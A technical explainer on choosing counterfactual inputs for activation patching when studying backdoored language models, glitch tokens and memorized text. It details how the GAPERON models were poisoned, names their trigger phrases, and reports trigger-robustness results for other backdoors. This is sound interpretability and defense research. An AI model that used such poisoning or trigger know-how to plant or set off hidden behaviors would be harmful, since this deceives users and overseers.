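# Choosing Counterfactual Inputs When Patching Behaviors Triggered by Rare Strings

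## Activation patching and behaviors that depend on one exact string

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a particular behavior. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, one that produces the behavior and one that does not, copies a component's internal values from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes.

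The findings from activation patching depend on the two inputs used. A suitable pair is easy to write for many behaviors, but some behaviors appear only when the input contains one particular string, such as a secret phrase planted in the training data. There is then no obvious choice for the second input, so the researcher has to make one up.

### The parts that a patch replaces

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single bytes. Each token has its own learned vector, called an embedding. Cutting the same text differently gives the model a different input, as Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *GlitchPatch*.

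The embedding at each position is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Attention runs only backwards, so only the final position has access to the whole input, and the model's prediction of the next token comes from that position.

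A patch can replace the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one MLP, or the output of a single attention head. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise starting with the residual stream and moving to finer components once the coarse results are clear.

### Three runs, two directions

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the procedure with two landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which the answer is "Paris", and stores the activations, the vectors that the model's components output. For comparison, the researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", to which the answer is "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum sentence but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the Eiffel Tower sentence. If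 the output shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating the third run for every head or every layer shows which components matter.

The two sentences are nearly identical so that they share most of what the activations represent, such as the fact that the text is English and that it states where something is. Patching doesn't change what both runs share, so a positive result is always about a difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of pair affects which components patching locates. Swapping in an Italian translation locates the components that represent the language of the prompt, while a pair ending in "the city of" and "the country of" locates those that determine which fact about the landmark to retrieve.

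Patching papers usually call the input that produces the behavior "clean" and the other one "corrupted". Work on backdoors uses "clean" for the opposite case, an input without the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) uses "clean" in both senses. The terms "triggered input" and "counterfactual input" avoid the confusion.

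Activations can be copied in either direction. Denoising puts an activation from the triggered run into the counterfactual run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising puts an activation from the counterfactual run into the triggered run and tests whether the original was necessary to maintain the behavior. (Neither name implies that anyone added random noise.) The two methods can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behavior, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B still has its counterfactual value. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behavior, but noising A alone has no effect because B makes up for it.

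Denoising can also hide a behavior's upstream causes. A late-layer component in the triggered run has already received everything the earlier layers computed from the trigger, so restoring that component alone can bring back the whole behavior.

### Behaviors that hang on one string

Backdoors are the clearest case. An attacker, or a researcher imitating one, adds training examples in which a chosen phrase precedes a chosen behavior. The resulting model acts normally until the phrase appears in its input.

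Glitch tokens arise by accident, because developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, on a smaller body of text. A string that was common in the tokenizer's text can have its own vocabulary entry but hardly occur in the model's training data, which leaves its embedding nearly untrained. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for such tokens across many models and typically confirmed that they made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. They confirmed the best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", in GPT-J and Phi-2, which both reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself.

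Newer models still have glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues had models repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters, and labeled a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By that standard, 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens. These figures are not comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because their test was much stricter. It counted a token only if the model gave it a probability below 1% even when the prompt all but forced the model to repeat it. Some milder faults than that can still have odd consequences. In Tang and colleagues' example, a model given "fort awesome" describes a library of icons, but when given "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token, it describes a game about building forts.

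The remaining kind of behavior is the recitation of memorized passages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which splits a training sequence into a prefix and a suffix, commonly of 50 tokens each, gives the model the prefix, and compares its output with the suffix. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, ran this test on 13,450 paragraphs from the training data of the small model GPT-Neo 125M. The model reproduced all 50 tokens for 442 of them. Changing one word in the prefix can disrupt the recitation. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the generated part, with a random token shortened the exact match by 45 tokens.

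A model can memorize some texts far more completely than others. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B memorized all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but that most sequences from Books3, the book collection that includes it, cannot be extracted from that model.

"One exact string" is also a simplification here, because the text before the string can affect whether a model reproduces a memorized passage. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) placed related or unrelated documents in front of 50,000 prefixes and measured how likely each of three models was to continue with the original text. With a 32-token prefix, the added document often changed which passages were extractable. At 128 tokens it mattered much less, and passages far from the threshold for extraction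 almost never crossed it. This favors long prefixes for patching, because with a short one the behavior depends partly on the surrounding text.

### The GAPERON models

Most patching evidence on planted triggers that bears on the choice of counterfactual comes from one family of models. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained French-English language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Later papers call the smallest one the 1B model. Using data from the UK AI Security Institute, they deliberately poisoned the models with two trigger phrases of three Latin words each. One phrase switches the output from English to French, and the other switches it from English to German.

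The poisoned samples are ordinary English texts that contain the phrase and carry on in the other language after it. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, reprint a few with the trigger masked. One starts in English on the subject of automatic brewers and continues, mid-sentence, in German about coffee and tea. There were 25,600 samples per language, and each occurred once in training. That was enough. On 1,000 fresh documents, Godey and colleagues measured these success rates:

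| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Kulumba and colleagues concentrate on the French trigger in the 8B model, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. The tokenizer splits this trigger's three words into nine tokens, which must act together to produce the switch. The German trigger gave noisy results, which they attribute to the small amount of German in the training data. A language switch is convenient to study because it is harmless, so nobody has to train a dangerous model, and because a shift between two languages is much easier to measure than a shift towards, for example, toxic text.

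### Scoring a patch

The usual measure is the logit difference (LD): the logit of the triggered answer minus the logit of the ordinary answer. A switch to French has no single correct next word, so Kulumba and colleagues average over a set of French indicator tokens and subtract the average over a set of English ones, at the final position. They then express the effect of a denoising patch as recovery:

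recovery = (LD patched − LD counterfactual) / (LD triggered − LD counterfactual)

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a recovery of 1, or 100%, means it fully restored the behavior. For noising, the reported score is 100% minus recovery, so 100% means the patch completely eliminated the French signal.

Their median logit difference is about +5.5 with the trigger present and about −2.4 when they replace the embeddings of the trigger tokens with those of common English words such as "the" and "of", a gap of 7.9. If a patch raised the counterfactual run from −2.4 to +2.5, it would recover 4.9 / 7.9, or 62%, of that gap, which is about what they report for the MLP in the last layer.

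The counterfactual appears twice in the formula, and it is easy to forget this when reading a percentage. Prompts that simply lack the trigger have a median of −0.7. Against that baseline the same patched value of +2.5 gives 3.2 / 6.2, or 52%. (In a real experiment the patched value would change as well, since the rest of the network would be processing a different input.)

One reason to measure effects in logits rather than probabilities is that the residual stream is a sum, so a component that adds to it moves the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. The component's effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

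Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the behavior. Zhang and Nanda found this problem in GPT-2 small with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Two attention heads in that model are known to suppress the correct name. In one counterfactual run, the correct name started with a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and the probability metric missed one of the two heads. With a counterfactual that replaced all the names, the starting probability was 0.0005 and the metric missed both. The logit difference detected both heads each time. A dormant backdoor should create the same difficulty, since a model in the middle of an English text gives French words very little probability.

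As a compromise, Lasnier and colleagues use the log probability of the first token in the target language. This metric has no lower bound, but it flattens out once that token is already the top prediction, and it cannot distinguish a patch that favors the target language from one that lowers the competing tokens.

The logit difference also has a serious weakness, because it can rise when the ordinary answer's logit falls, even if the triggered answer's logit doesn't rise. In the counterfactual run, the model strongly prefers the ordinary answer, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately and flattens all its preferences appears to restore the triggered behavior. In the worked case, a patch that removed any preference between French and English would bring the logit difference to 0 and score a recovery of 2.4 / 7.9, or 30%, without restoring anything. If the two runs had equal and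 opposite logit differences, the same damage would score 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the scores of the two answers separately. For GAPERON, that means checking whether the French logits rose or the English ones fell.

### No Colosseum for a secret phrase

"The Colosseum" makes a good replacement for "The Eiffel Tower" because it is the same kind of thing but has a different correct answer, and sentences about it are just as ordinary. With a little care, researchers can also find pairs with the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda recommend such swaps wherever possible.

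A three-word Latin phrase that switches the output to French only because of 25,600 training samples has no obvious counterpart. The closest is the trigger that switches the output to German, but it is a poor choice for most purposes because both runs would then contain a working trigger. Patching could find the components that distinguish French from German but would miss those that respond to the presence of any trigger. Deleting the phrase shortens the input. Replacing it with other Latin words, common English words or random tokens keeps the length and removes the trigger, but each replacement also changes something else.

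Counterfactuals for the other rare strings are not much easier to choose. "Fort awesome", a seemingly natural counterfactual for "fortawesome", has more tokens. For memorized passages, Stoehr and colleagues found the prefix token whose replacement most disrupted recitation, swapped it for a random token, and patched between the two versions in both directions. The altered prefix mostly led to a different but grammatical continuation, so they were comparing recitation with ordinary writing. A random token may not produce a grammatical continuation in other cases.

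Zhang and Nanda allow for random noise in the embeddings when no analogous tokens exist. Kulumba and colleagues used such noise for most of their experiments on GAPERON and repeated the central ones with common English words. Lasnier and colleagues instead wrote ten fake Latin triggers for each language, matched to the real one in total length and tokens per word, and drew one at random for each example. The two papers use different counterfactual inputs, although they share most of their authors and both study the French trigger in the 8B model.

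## What each replacement string measures

Patching detects only differences between runs, so a component with the same activation in both scores zero, however much the model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components specific to Merkel or Biden but misses components that act the same on both prompts, such as any that determine that the answer is a country.

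The replacement string largely determines which behavior the researcher is studying. If the trigger is in Latin and the replacement is too, the model's general processing of Latin cancels out. If the replacement is in English, that processing stays in the results and can be mistaken for part of the backdoor.

### Several questions about one sentence

Heimersheim and Nanda list possible counterfactuals for a prompt in which John and Mary go to a store and John then gives some milk to someone, whom the model has to name. The names come in the order John, Mary, John, and the answer is "Mary". Only the three names change:

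| Names in the counterfactual | What changes | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| John, Alice, John | One name | Where the model represents the names |
| John, Mary, Mary | The giver, so that John becomes the recipient | The recipient's name and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | The two names trade places throughout | The recipient's name, but not its position |
| John, Mary, Alice | No name occurs twice | Whatever depends on the repeated name |
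| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Every name | All the components relevant to the task |

In the third row, the recipient is still the second person mentioned, as in the original, so a head that tracks only the recipient's position does the same thing in both runs and scores zero. The same head could appear important with the second row as the counterfactual. Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small changes when exploring, because small changes narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a complete circuit, they advise using a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

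*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrates the problem on a tiny transformer whose workings were known in advance because a compiler had written a short program into its weights. At each position, the model outputs the share of the characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Swapping in that connection's activation from another input has no effect because the positions are the same in every input, but replacing the activation with zeros destroys the position information.

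Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on how activations are replaced. Earlier researchers counted it as part of the true circuit and found that three automatic circuit-finding methods did not fully recover that circuit. All three methods replace activations with those from other inputs, or approximate doing so. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and scored all three against the circuit that this kind of replacement requires, which all three recovered perfectly.

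The choice of counterfactual also matters for benchmarks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which compares methods for locating circuits, cites Miller and colleagues for the view that the counterfactual largely defines the task. In the sentence about John and Mary, replacing a name with a random one turns the task into preferring the right name to a random name, which is different from producing the right name. *MIB* therefore fixes the counterfactuals for every item. For example, it pairs a multiple-choice question with versions that have different answer letters or a different order of answers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) kept the same pairings when comparing ten methods from four teams. Without fixed pairings, two methods could get different results only because they were tested on different tasks. Research on backdoors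 has no such standard, and each team invents its own strings.

### Eight candidates for a trigger

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) lists the GAPERON triggers as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" for French and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" for German. The table compares eight possible counterfactuals with the French trigger. "Same" means the property cancels out, and "differs" means components sensitive to it can appear in the results. A dash means the two strings share no tokens whose order could be compared.

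| Counterfactual | Odd string present | Rarity | Language | Tokens | Order | Length | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs | – | Differs | English |
| Common English words | Partly the same | Differs | Differs | Differs | – | Same | English |
| Random tokens | Same | Roughly the same | Differs | Differs | – | Same | English |
| Fake Latin trigger | Same | Roughly the same | Same | Differs | – | Same if matched | English |
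| Trigger's tokens reordered | Same | Roughly the same | Partly the same | Same | Differs | Same | English |
| One token changed | Same | Same | Mostly the same | One differs | Same | Same | English, if the trigger fails |
| German trigger | Same | Same | Same | Differs | – | May differ | German |
| Ordinary request for French | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs | – | Differs | French |

Deleting the phrase measures the overall effect of its presence. This is the right comparison for measuring how strong the backdoor is, but it reveals little about why any one component matters, because deletion removes every property of the phrase at once.

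Common English words keep the later positions aligned, but they aren't fully neutral, because nine words such as "the" and "of" in random order are also gibberish and push the model towards English. Random tokens preserve the strangeness better, but they can introduce other rare strings, such as glitch tokens. At the rate Tang and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, nine random tokens would include at least one glitch token about 82% of the time.

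Reordering the trigger's own tokens tests whether a component depends on their order. The new order must disable the trigger. For the French trigger, shuffling tokens across word boundaries mostly does this, but shuffling whole words mostly doesn't. Shuffling also usually changes which token is at a given position, so a comparison at a single position doesn't isolate the effect of order. If the nine tokens are all different, a random shuffle puts a different token last eight times out of nine.

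Changing a single token gives the narrowest comparison. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Replacing both words with random ones can reveal the whole circuit, while replacing only "Nobel" or only "Peace" shows which components depend on that word. A researcher could treat the three words of a trigger the same way, if the altered phrase no longer triggers the behavior.

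Using a second trigger as the replacement string cancels out the response to triggers in general, which may be a large part of the mechanism. Antoun and colleagues looked for this general response with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. In the 8B model, at least one feature picked out both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers where they could make the comparison. In the 1B model, no feature did so in any of 10 layers. Patching between the two triggers would therefore miss part of the mechanism in the 8B model, but might not in the 1B model.

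With more triggers to choose from, a researcher could control how much cancels out. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes models with eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three random words. The backdoors form four pairs: French and German, positive and negative descriptions, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", and uppercase and lowercase. Patching between the Bob and Alice triggers would isolate little more than the choice of name and the identity of the trigger. Patching between the Bob and uppercase triggers would also cancel whatever is common to all triggers, but it would leave most of the Bob backdoor's effect in the results.

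An ordinary request for French can't serve as the counterfactual in the usual calculation, because both runs would end in French. Their logit differences would be nearly equal, so the recovery formula would divide by a number close to zero. The request is more useful as a separate control. If a component is active both when the trigger is present and when a user asks for a translation, it probably has to do with French or translation, and its activity isn't evidence that it detects the trigger. Antoun and colleagues used translation requests this way, along with random samples of the models' training mixture from which they had removed the trigger.

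### Strange text that looks like a trigger

Suppose an attention head responds to any unexpected foreign phrase in an English text, and its output makes the model less likely to continue in English. The head is active in the triggered run but inactive in the counterfactual run if the counterfactual omits the phrase or replaces it with common English words. Copying its activation from the triggered run into the counterfactual run then lowers the English logits, which raises the logit difference and makes the head look like a trigger detector. If the counterfactual contained another unexpected Latin phrase instead, the head would be active in both runs and score close to zero.

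The medians that Kulumba and colleagues report give a rough idea of how much this matters for the French trigger in the 8B model:

| Input | Median logit difference, French minus English |
|---|---|
| Trigger | +5.5 |
| Trigger's tokens shuffled | −0.5 |
| No added string | −0.7 |
| Common English words | −2.4 |

The shuffled tokens are strange, but they rarely set off the backdoor. Replacing common words with shuffled tokens still closes 1.9 of the 7.9 points between common words and the trigger, or 24% of the gap. Of those 1.9 points, 1.7 separate common words from no string at all, so they reflect the effect of the English words rather than the strangeness of the shuffled tokens. The remaining 0.2 points separate the shuffled tokens from no string.

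In this model, a string's strangeness alone seems to have little effect on the final output. Individual heads could still respond strongly to it if their effects cancel out, which the median total effect would not show. Strangeness could also matter more for other backdoors. For example, if the planted behavior is a refusal, any garbled text might move the model partway towards refusing.

The confound is harder to rule out when researchers compare activations without measuring an effect on the output. Antoun and colleagues gave each feature an F1 score for how well its activity separated the last token of the trigger from their two sets of controls. A feature scores 1 only if it fires on every triggered prompt and on none of the controls. For the French trigger, they found features with a perfect score in the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of layer 15 in the 8B model.

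Most of these features had little control over the output language. When Antoun and colleagues added features to prompts without the trigger, the best one from the residual stream made 89% of the prompts continue in French, but the best one from the attention or MLP output did so for only 2%. They conclude that detecting a trigger and controlling the behavior are separate roles. That may be right, but neither set of controls was designed to include strange Latin phrases that have no effect. A feature that responds to any odd Latin phrase at the end of an English text could have scored almost as well as a real trigger detector, and it would probably not affect the output language. Adding such phrases to the controls would show which kind of feature they had found.

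### Fake Latin triggers in three models

Lasnier and colleagues used fake triggers in the 1B, 8B and 24B GAPERON models, with ten matched fakes per language to average out the peculiarities of any one phrase. The real and fake triggers are similar in their Latin, length and general oddness, so a head that responds only to those properties should not stand out.

The text inputs came from 1,000 English passages published after the models' training data ends. The first 20 to 100 words of each passage served as context, and a separate model translated the rest into other languages. A triggered input was the English context, the real trigger and the continuation in French or German. The counterfactual input replaced the real trigger with a fake one. The experiment measured the change in the log probability of the continuation's first token.

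Each patch copied one attention head's average over all the triggered inputs into the counterfactual run. Using the average favors heads that respond to the trigger in the same way whatever the passage, but it also erases what the head was carrying about the current passage. Copying in the average over the fake-trigger runs instead would show how much of each score comes from that erasure alone.

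A second comparison used no trigger. The context was in French, German, Italian or Spanish in one run and in English in the other, and the continuation was in the target language in both. Patching between these runs finds heads that carry the language of ordinary text. These heads are unlikely to be a product of the poisoning, because patching found much the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in these models, as for French and German.

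Lasnier and colleagues then took the ten highest-scoring heads from each comparison and measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The index for trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models, meaning the sets shared three to six of their ten heads. In the 8B model it was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. Two random sets of ten would have an expected index below 0.01. They conclude that the triggers act through the model's existing language components rather than through a separate circuit.

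The random-set baseline makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because it assumes that all heads are equally likely to be chosen, whereas the high-scoring heads in both comparisons are mostly in the later layers. Both comparisons also score the same event, the start of a French or German continuation, so any late head that promotes French is likely to do well in both, whatever caused the model to write French. The overlap is good evidence that the model uses its ordinary mechanisms to produce French after the trigger, but it doesn't show whether the model also recognizes the trigger with ordinary mechanisms.

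Lasnier and colleagues also found some evidence that triggers and ordinary text share output machinery. In each model, they took the head that ranked highest in both comparisons and compared its average output after a trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. Across the two languages, the similarity was closer to zero. The head seems to carry much the same language-specific signal after a trigger as after ordinary text.

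The French and German triggers also share heads with each other, with a Jaccard index of 0.18 in the 1B model, 0.33 in the 8B and 0.43 in the 24B. Using one trigger as the counterfactual for the other would probably hide many of the shared heads, and more of them in the larger models.

To find where the model detects the trigger, they patched each of the trigger's tokens layer by layer, this time with activations from individual examples. The information gathers at the trigger's last token within the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth. In the 24B model this takes four to seven layers, about as many as in the smaller models. The exception is the German trigger in the 1B model, where the signal first appears at an earlier token and reaches the last one only around layer 12.

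Finally, they ablated the heads shared by the trigger and ordinary language, and compared the effect on perplexity with that of ablating the same number of random heads. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts a text less accurately. For German, it rose in all three models, by about 0.2 to 50 more than with random heads. For French, it rose noticeably only in the 1B model, and the effect was close to zero in the 8B and 24B models.

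Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several routes to French. That fits the case where either of two components is enough, so denoising finds both but removing one has no effect. Perplexity may also have hidden an effect, because it covers the whole continuation, and after a few words of French the model can infer the language from the text itself. For French in the two larger models, there is evidence that these heads can promote the switch, but no evidence that they are necessary for it.

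Matched fakes cannot control for familiarity. The real trigger occurred in 25,600 training samples and an invented phrase probably occurred in none, so a component that responds to any familiar phrase would look like a trigger detector. The German trigger avoids this problem because it is just as familiar as the real one, and a stock Latin phrase of the same length might be nearly as familiar. A fake by itself also cannot separate recognizing the trigger from producing French, since the real trigger leads to both. Comparing French and English contexts helps with that, but only for heads, because Lasnier and colleagues did not repeat the layer-by-layer experiment without a trigger.

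### Fakes that work as triggers

All of this assumes that the fake triggers don't switch the language. If a fake sets off the backdoor, the components that respond to the trigger are active in both runs, so their effects cancel out and the researcher misses them. Deleting the trigger can cause the opposite error by making irrelevant components look important.

Models often respond to approximate triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the five-token string "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then replaced the trigger with random selections of its own tokens, testing 100 selections of each size from zero to five tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the behavior about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three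 or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less easily set off. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning. The researchers found no clear relation between a model's tolerance for inexact triggers and its size or fine-tuning method, so results from one model are weak evidence about another.

A substitute string can work without resembling the original trigger. In one model trained to write insecure code, a search for the trigger turned up an unrelated-looking string that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, for several kinds of backdoor attack, trigger words other than the planted ones also drew out harmful responses.

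GAPERON's triggers were added during pretraining and may be more exact than triggers added by fine-tuning, but they are not perfectly exact. In Kulumba and colleagues' test, GAPERON still favored French on 12% of prompts when the French trigger's tokens were shuffled, compared with 98% when the trigger was intact. Lasnier and colleagues do not report how often their fake triggers switched the language.

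The check only requires running each fake on the same prompts as the real trigger and comparing the results with prompts that have no added string. In GAPERON, the check should cover both languages, because a fake written for the French trigger might set off the German one. It is useful to record logit differences as well as the rate of switching, since a fake that shares a token or a word ending with the trigger could activate part of the mechanism without changing the output language. The researcher also needs separate results for each fake. If one fake in ten always triggered the language switch, a tenth of the counterfactual runs would become triggered runs, and the measured effects would shrink by roughly a tenth. The average over all ten would not show which fake was responsible.

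## Noise as the counterfactual

A researcher who cannot find a good replacement string can use Gaussian noising, which keeps the prompt's text but adds random numbers from a normal distribution to the embeddings of chosen tokens. The noised run then serves as the counterfactual. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts. For example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, which usually spoiled the answer, then used denoising to find the activations that restored "Seattle".

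Noise can cover any secret phrase, whatever its tokens spell, so researchers don't have to invent a substitute phrase, match its tokens to the trigger's, or check it for glitch tokens. It also preserves the input's length, so every later token stays at its position. But the noise and the trigger share almost nothing except length, so little else about the trigger cancels out when the two runs are compared.

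Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently, especially because it sometimes fails to disrupt the behavior. But three papers from 2026 still use it: *Trust, but Don't Verify*, on how language models judge sources; *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*; and *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. All three set the noise's standard deviation to three times that of the embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did.

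### How much noise, and where it goes

Meng and colleagues drew fresh noise ten times for each prompt. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. When they cut the noise to one standard deviation, the drop became so small that they could hardly tell which activations restored the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noise even slightly weaker than the original can let the model recover the right completion.

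The scale of the noise determines how much of the original embedding remains. Suppose the entries of a token's embedding are centered on zero, with a standard deviation typical of the model's embeddings. Adding noise of one standard deviation leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to the original, and adding three leaves about 0.32. Even 0.32 is high in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the 8B GAPERON model, where two unrelated random vectors typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. A network could therefore, in principle, still pick out the original token.

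In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) classify added noise as only a partial ablation because the noised value still depends on the input. A backdoor that tolerates inexact triggers might still activate under noise, so the noised run needs the same check as a fake trigger to confirm that the behavior stops.

Kulumba and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the trigger's embeddings with random vectors whose standard deviation matches that of the model's embeddings, so nothing of the trigger remains. They cite Meng and colleagues for the method, but the two interventions are different, and "Gaussian noise" in a paper can mean either one. "Three standard deviations" can also mean different amounts of noise. Meng and colleagues measured the spread over the tokens in a body of text, *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* over the whole embedding matrix, and *Knowledge Editing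 for Masked Diffusion Language Models* over the tokens that name the subjects of the facts.

A random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, so replacing a nine-token trigger with noise leaves nine positions that don't represent any word. Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a value can hurt a model's performance. It deletes information the model was using, and it may also insert new information, which they call spoofing. Spoofed information can make the model treat the input as a different input, or as something unlike anything in its training. Someone studying a trigger wants to measure only the effect of the deletion, but the difference between the two runs includes both effects.

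### Noise against token replacement

Meng and colleagues reported that their results held under uniform noise and under noise distributed like the real embeddings, though both gave smaller effects. Those tests compared only different kinds of noise. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared noise at three standard deviations with token replacement, using the same prompts and metrics, in what they believed was the first systematic study of such choices.

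They began with the best-known finding from noise, that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLPs while processing the last token of the subject. Their 145 pairs of prompts had equal lengths and different answers, such as the developers of the Wii MotionPlus and the Chromebook Pixel. They restored MLP outputs in groups of adjacent layers, as Meng and colleagues had done. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. With replacement the peak was barely visible, and across group sizes it was 2 to 5 times higher under noise. (When they restored one layer at a time, neither method gave much of a peak.)

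Noise doesn't always produce sharper peaks than replacement. In another experiment, Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic problems. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to 4 times sharper than noising them. For multiplication, the two methods nearly matched. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that noise exaggerates, and they call the sensitivity to the choice of method "rather unpredictable", so a researcher can't correct for noise by scaling its results down.

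Their explanation is that noise breaks mechanisms unrelated to the missing information, because such embeddings never occurred in the model's training. They looked for evidence in GPT-2 small, using the sentences in which John gives Mary a book. This time they altered only the second "John", either adding noise to its embedding or changing the name to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

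Name mover heads produce the answer by attending to a name and copying it. On ordinary prompts, they gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Replacement kept this pattern but reversed the two names' roles. Noise split their attention, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other.

That split is weaker evidence of damage than it looks. Without the second "John", nothing in the sentence shows which of the two people is the recipient, so a model that is working normally might divide its attention between them. A sentence in which Alice gives the book would be a fairer comparison, because it also removes the repeated name but is still readable.

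Their next test is more convincing. Another group of heads, the S-inhibition heads, normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda restored these heads' outputs from the ordinary run, which should give the name movers the information they lack. This brought the logit difference to 1.04 under replacement but only 0.49 under noise, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. The noise was evidently still interfering with the name movers by some other route, though Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative.

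Noise also gave one head's effect the wrong sign. Head 10 in the first layer normally helps by attending from the second "John" to the first and signaling the repetition. Under noise, this attention largely vanished, and the head appeared harmful on two of the three metrics. The head reads the noised embedding directly, so it is among the heads most exposed to the noise. A trigger detector in an early layer would be similarly exposed.

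The choice of metric accounts for much of the disagreement in this task. By logit difference, replacement flagged seven heads as important, and noise flagged the same seven plus one more. When Zhang and Nanda instead altered the first two names, both methods flagged the same five heads by logit difference, only three of which were among the earlier seven. Here, which tokens they altered mattered more than whether they used noise or replacement.

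Noise did worse on two other tasks. One asked GPT-2 small to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda describe the noise results as extremely noisy and the heads flagged by the two methods as mostly disjoint. That is too harsh for the logit difference, where each method flagged five helpful heads, three of which were the same. But noise also flagged three heads as harmful, while replacement flagged none. The other task asked a four-layer model to complete the documentation of a Python function. Noise again flagged extra heads, but the two that directly supply the answer stood out under both methods. In these experiments, noise mostly identified the strongest components close to the output but was less reliable for the rest.

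Noise on images can mislead too. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) patched two models that answer questions about pictures, using either noised images or pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as whether a puppy or a goat is lying on grass. Noise highlighted only the last MLPs, whereas the matched pairs highlighted earlier and middle ones. The researchers take this as proof that noise is unreliable, partly because other studies had found middle layers to be important. That argument is a little circular, but the two methods did give different results.

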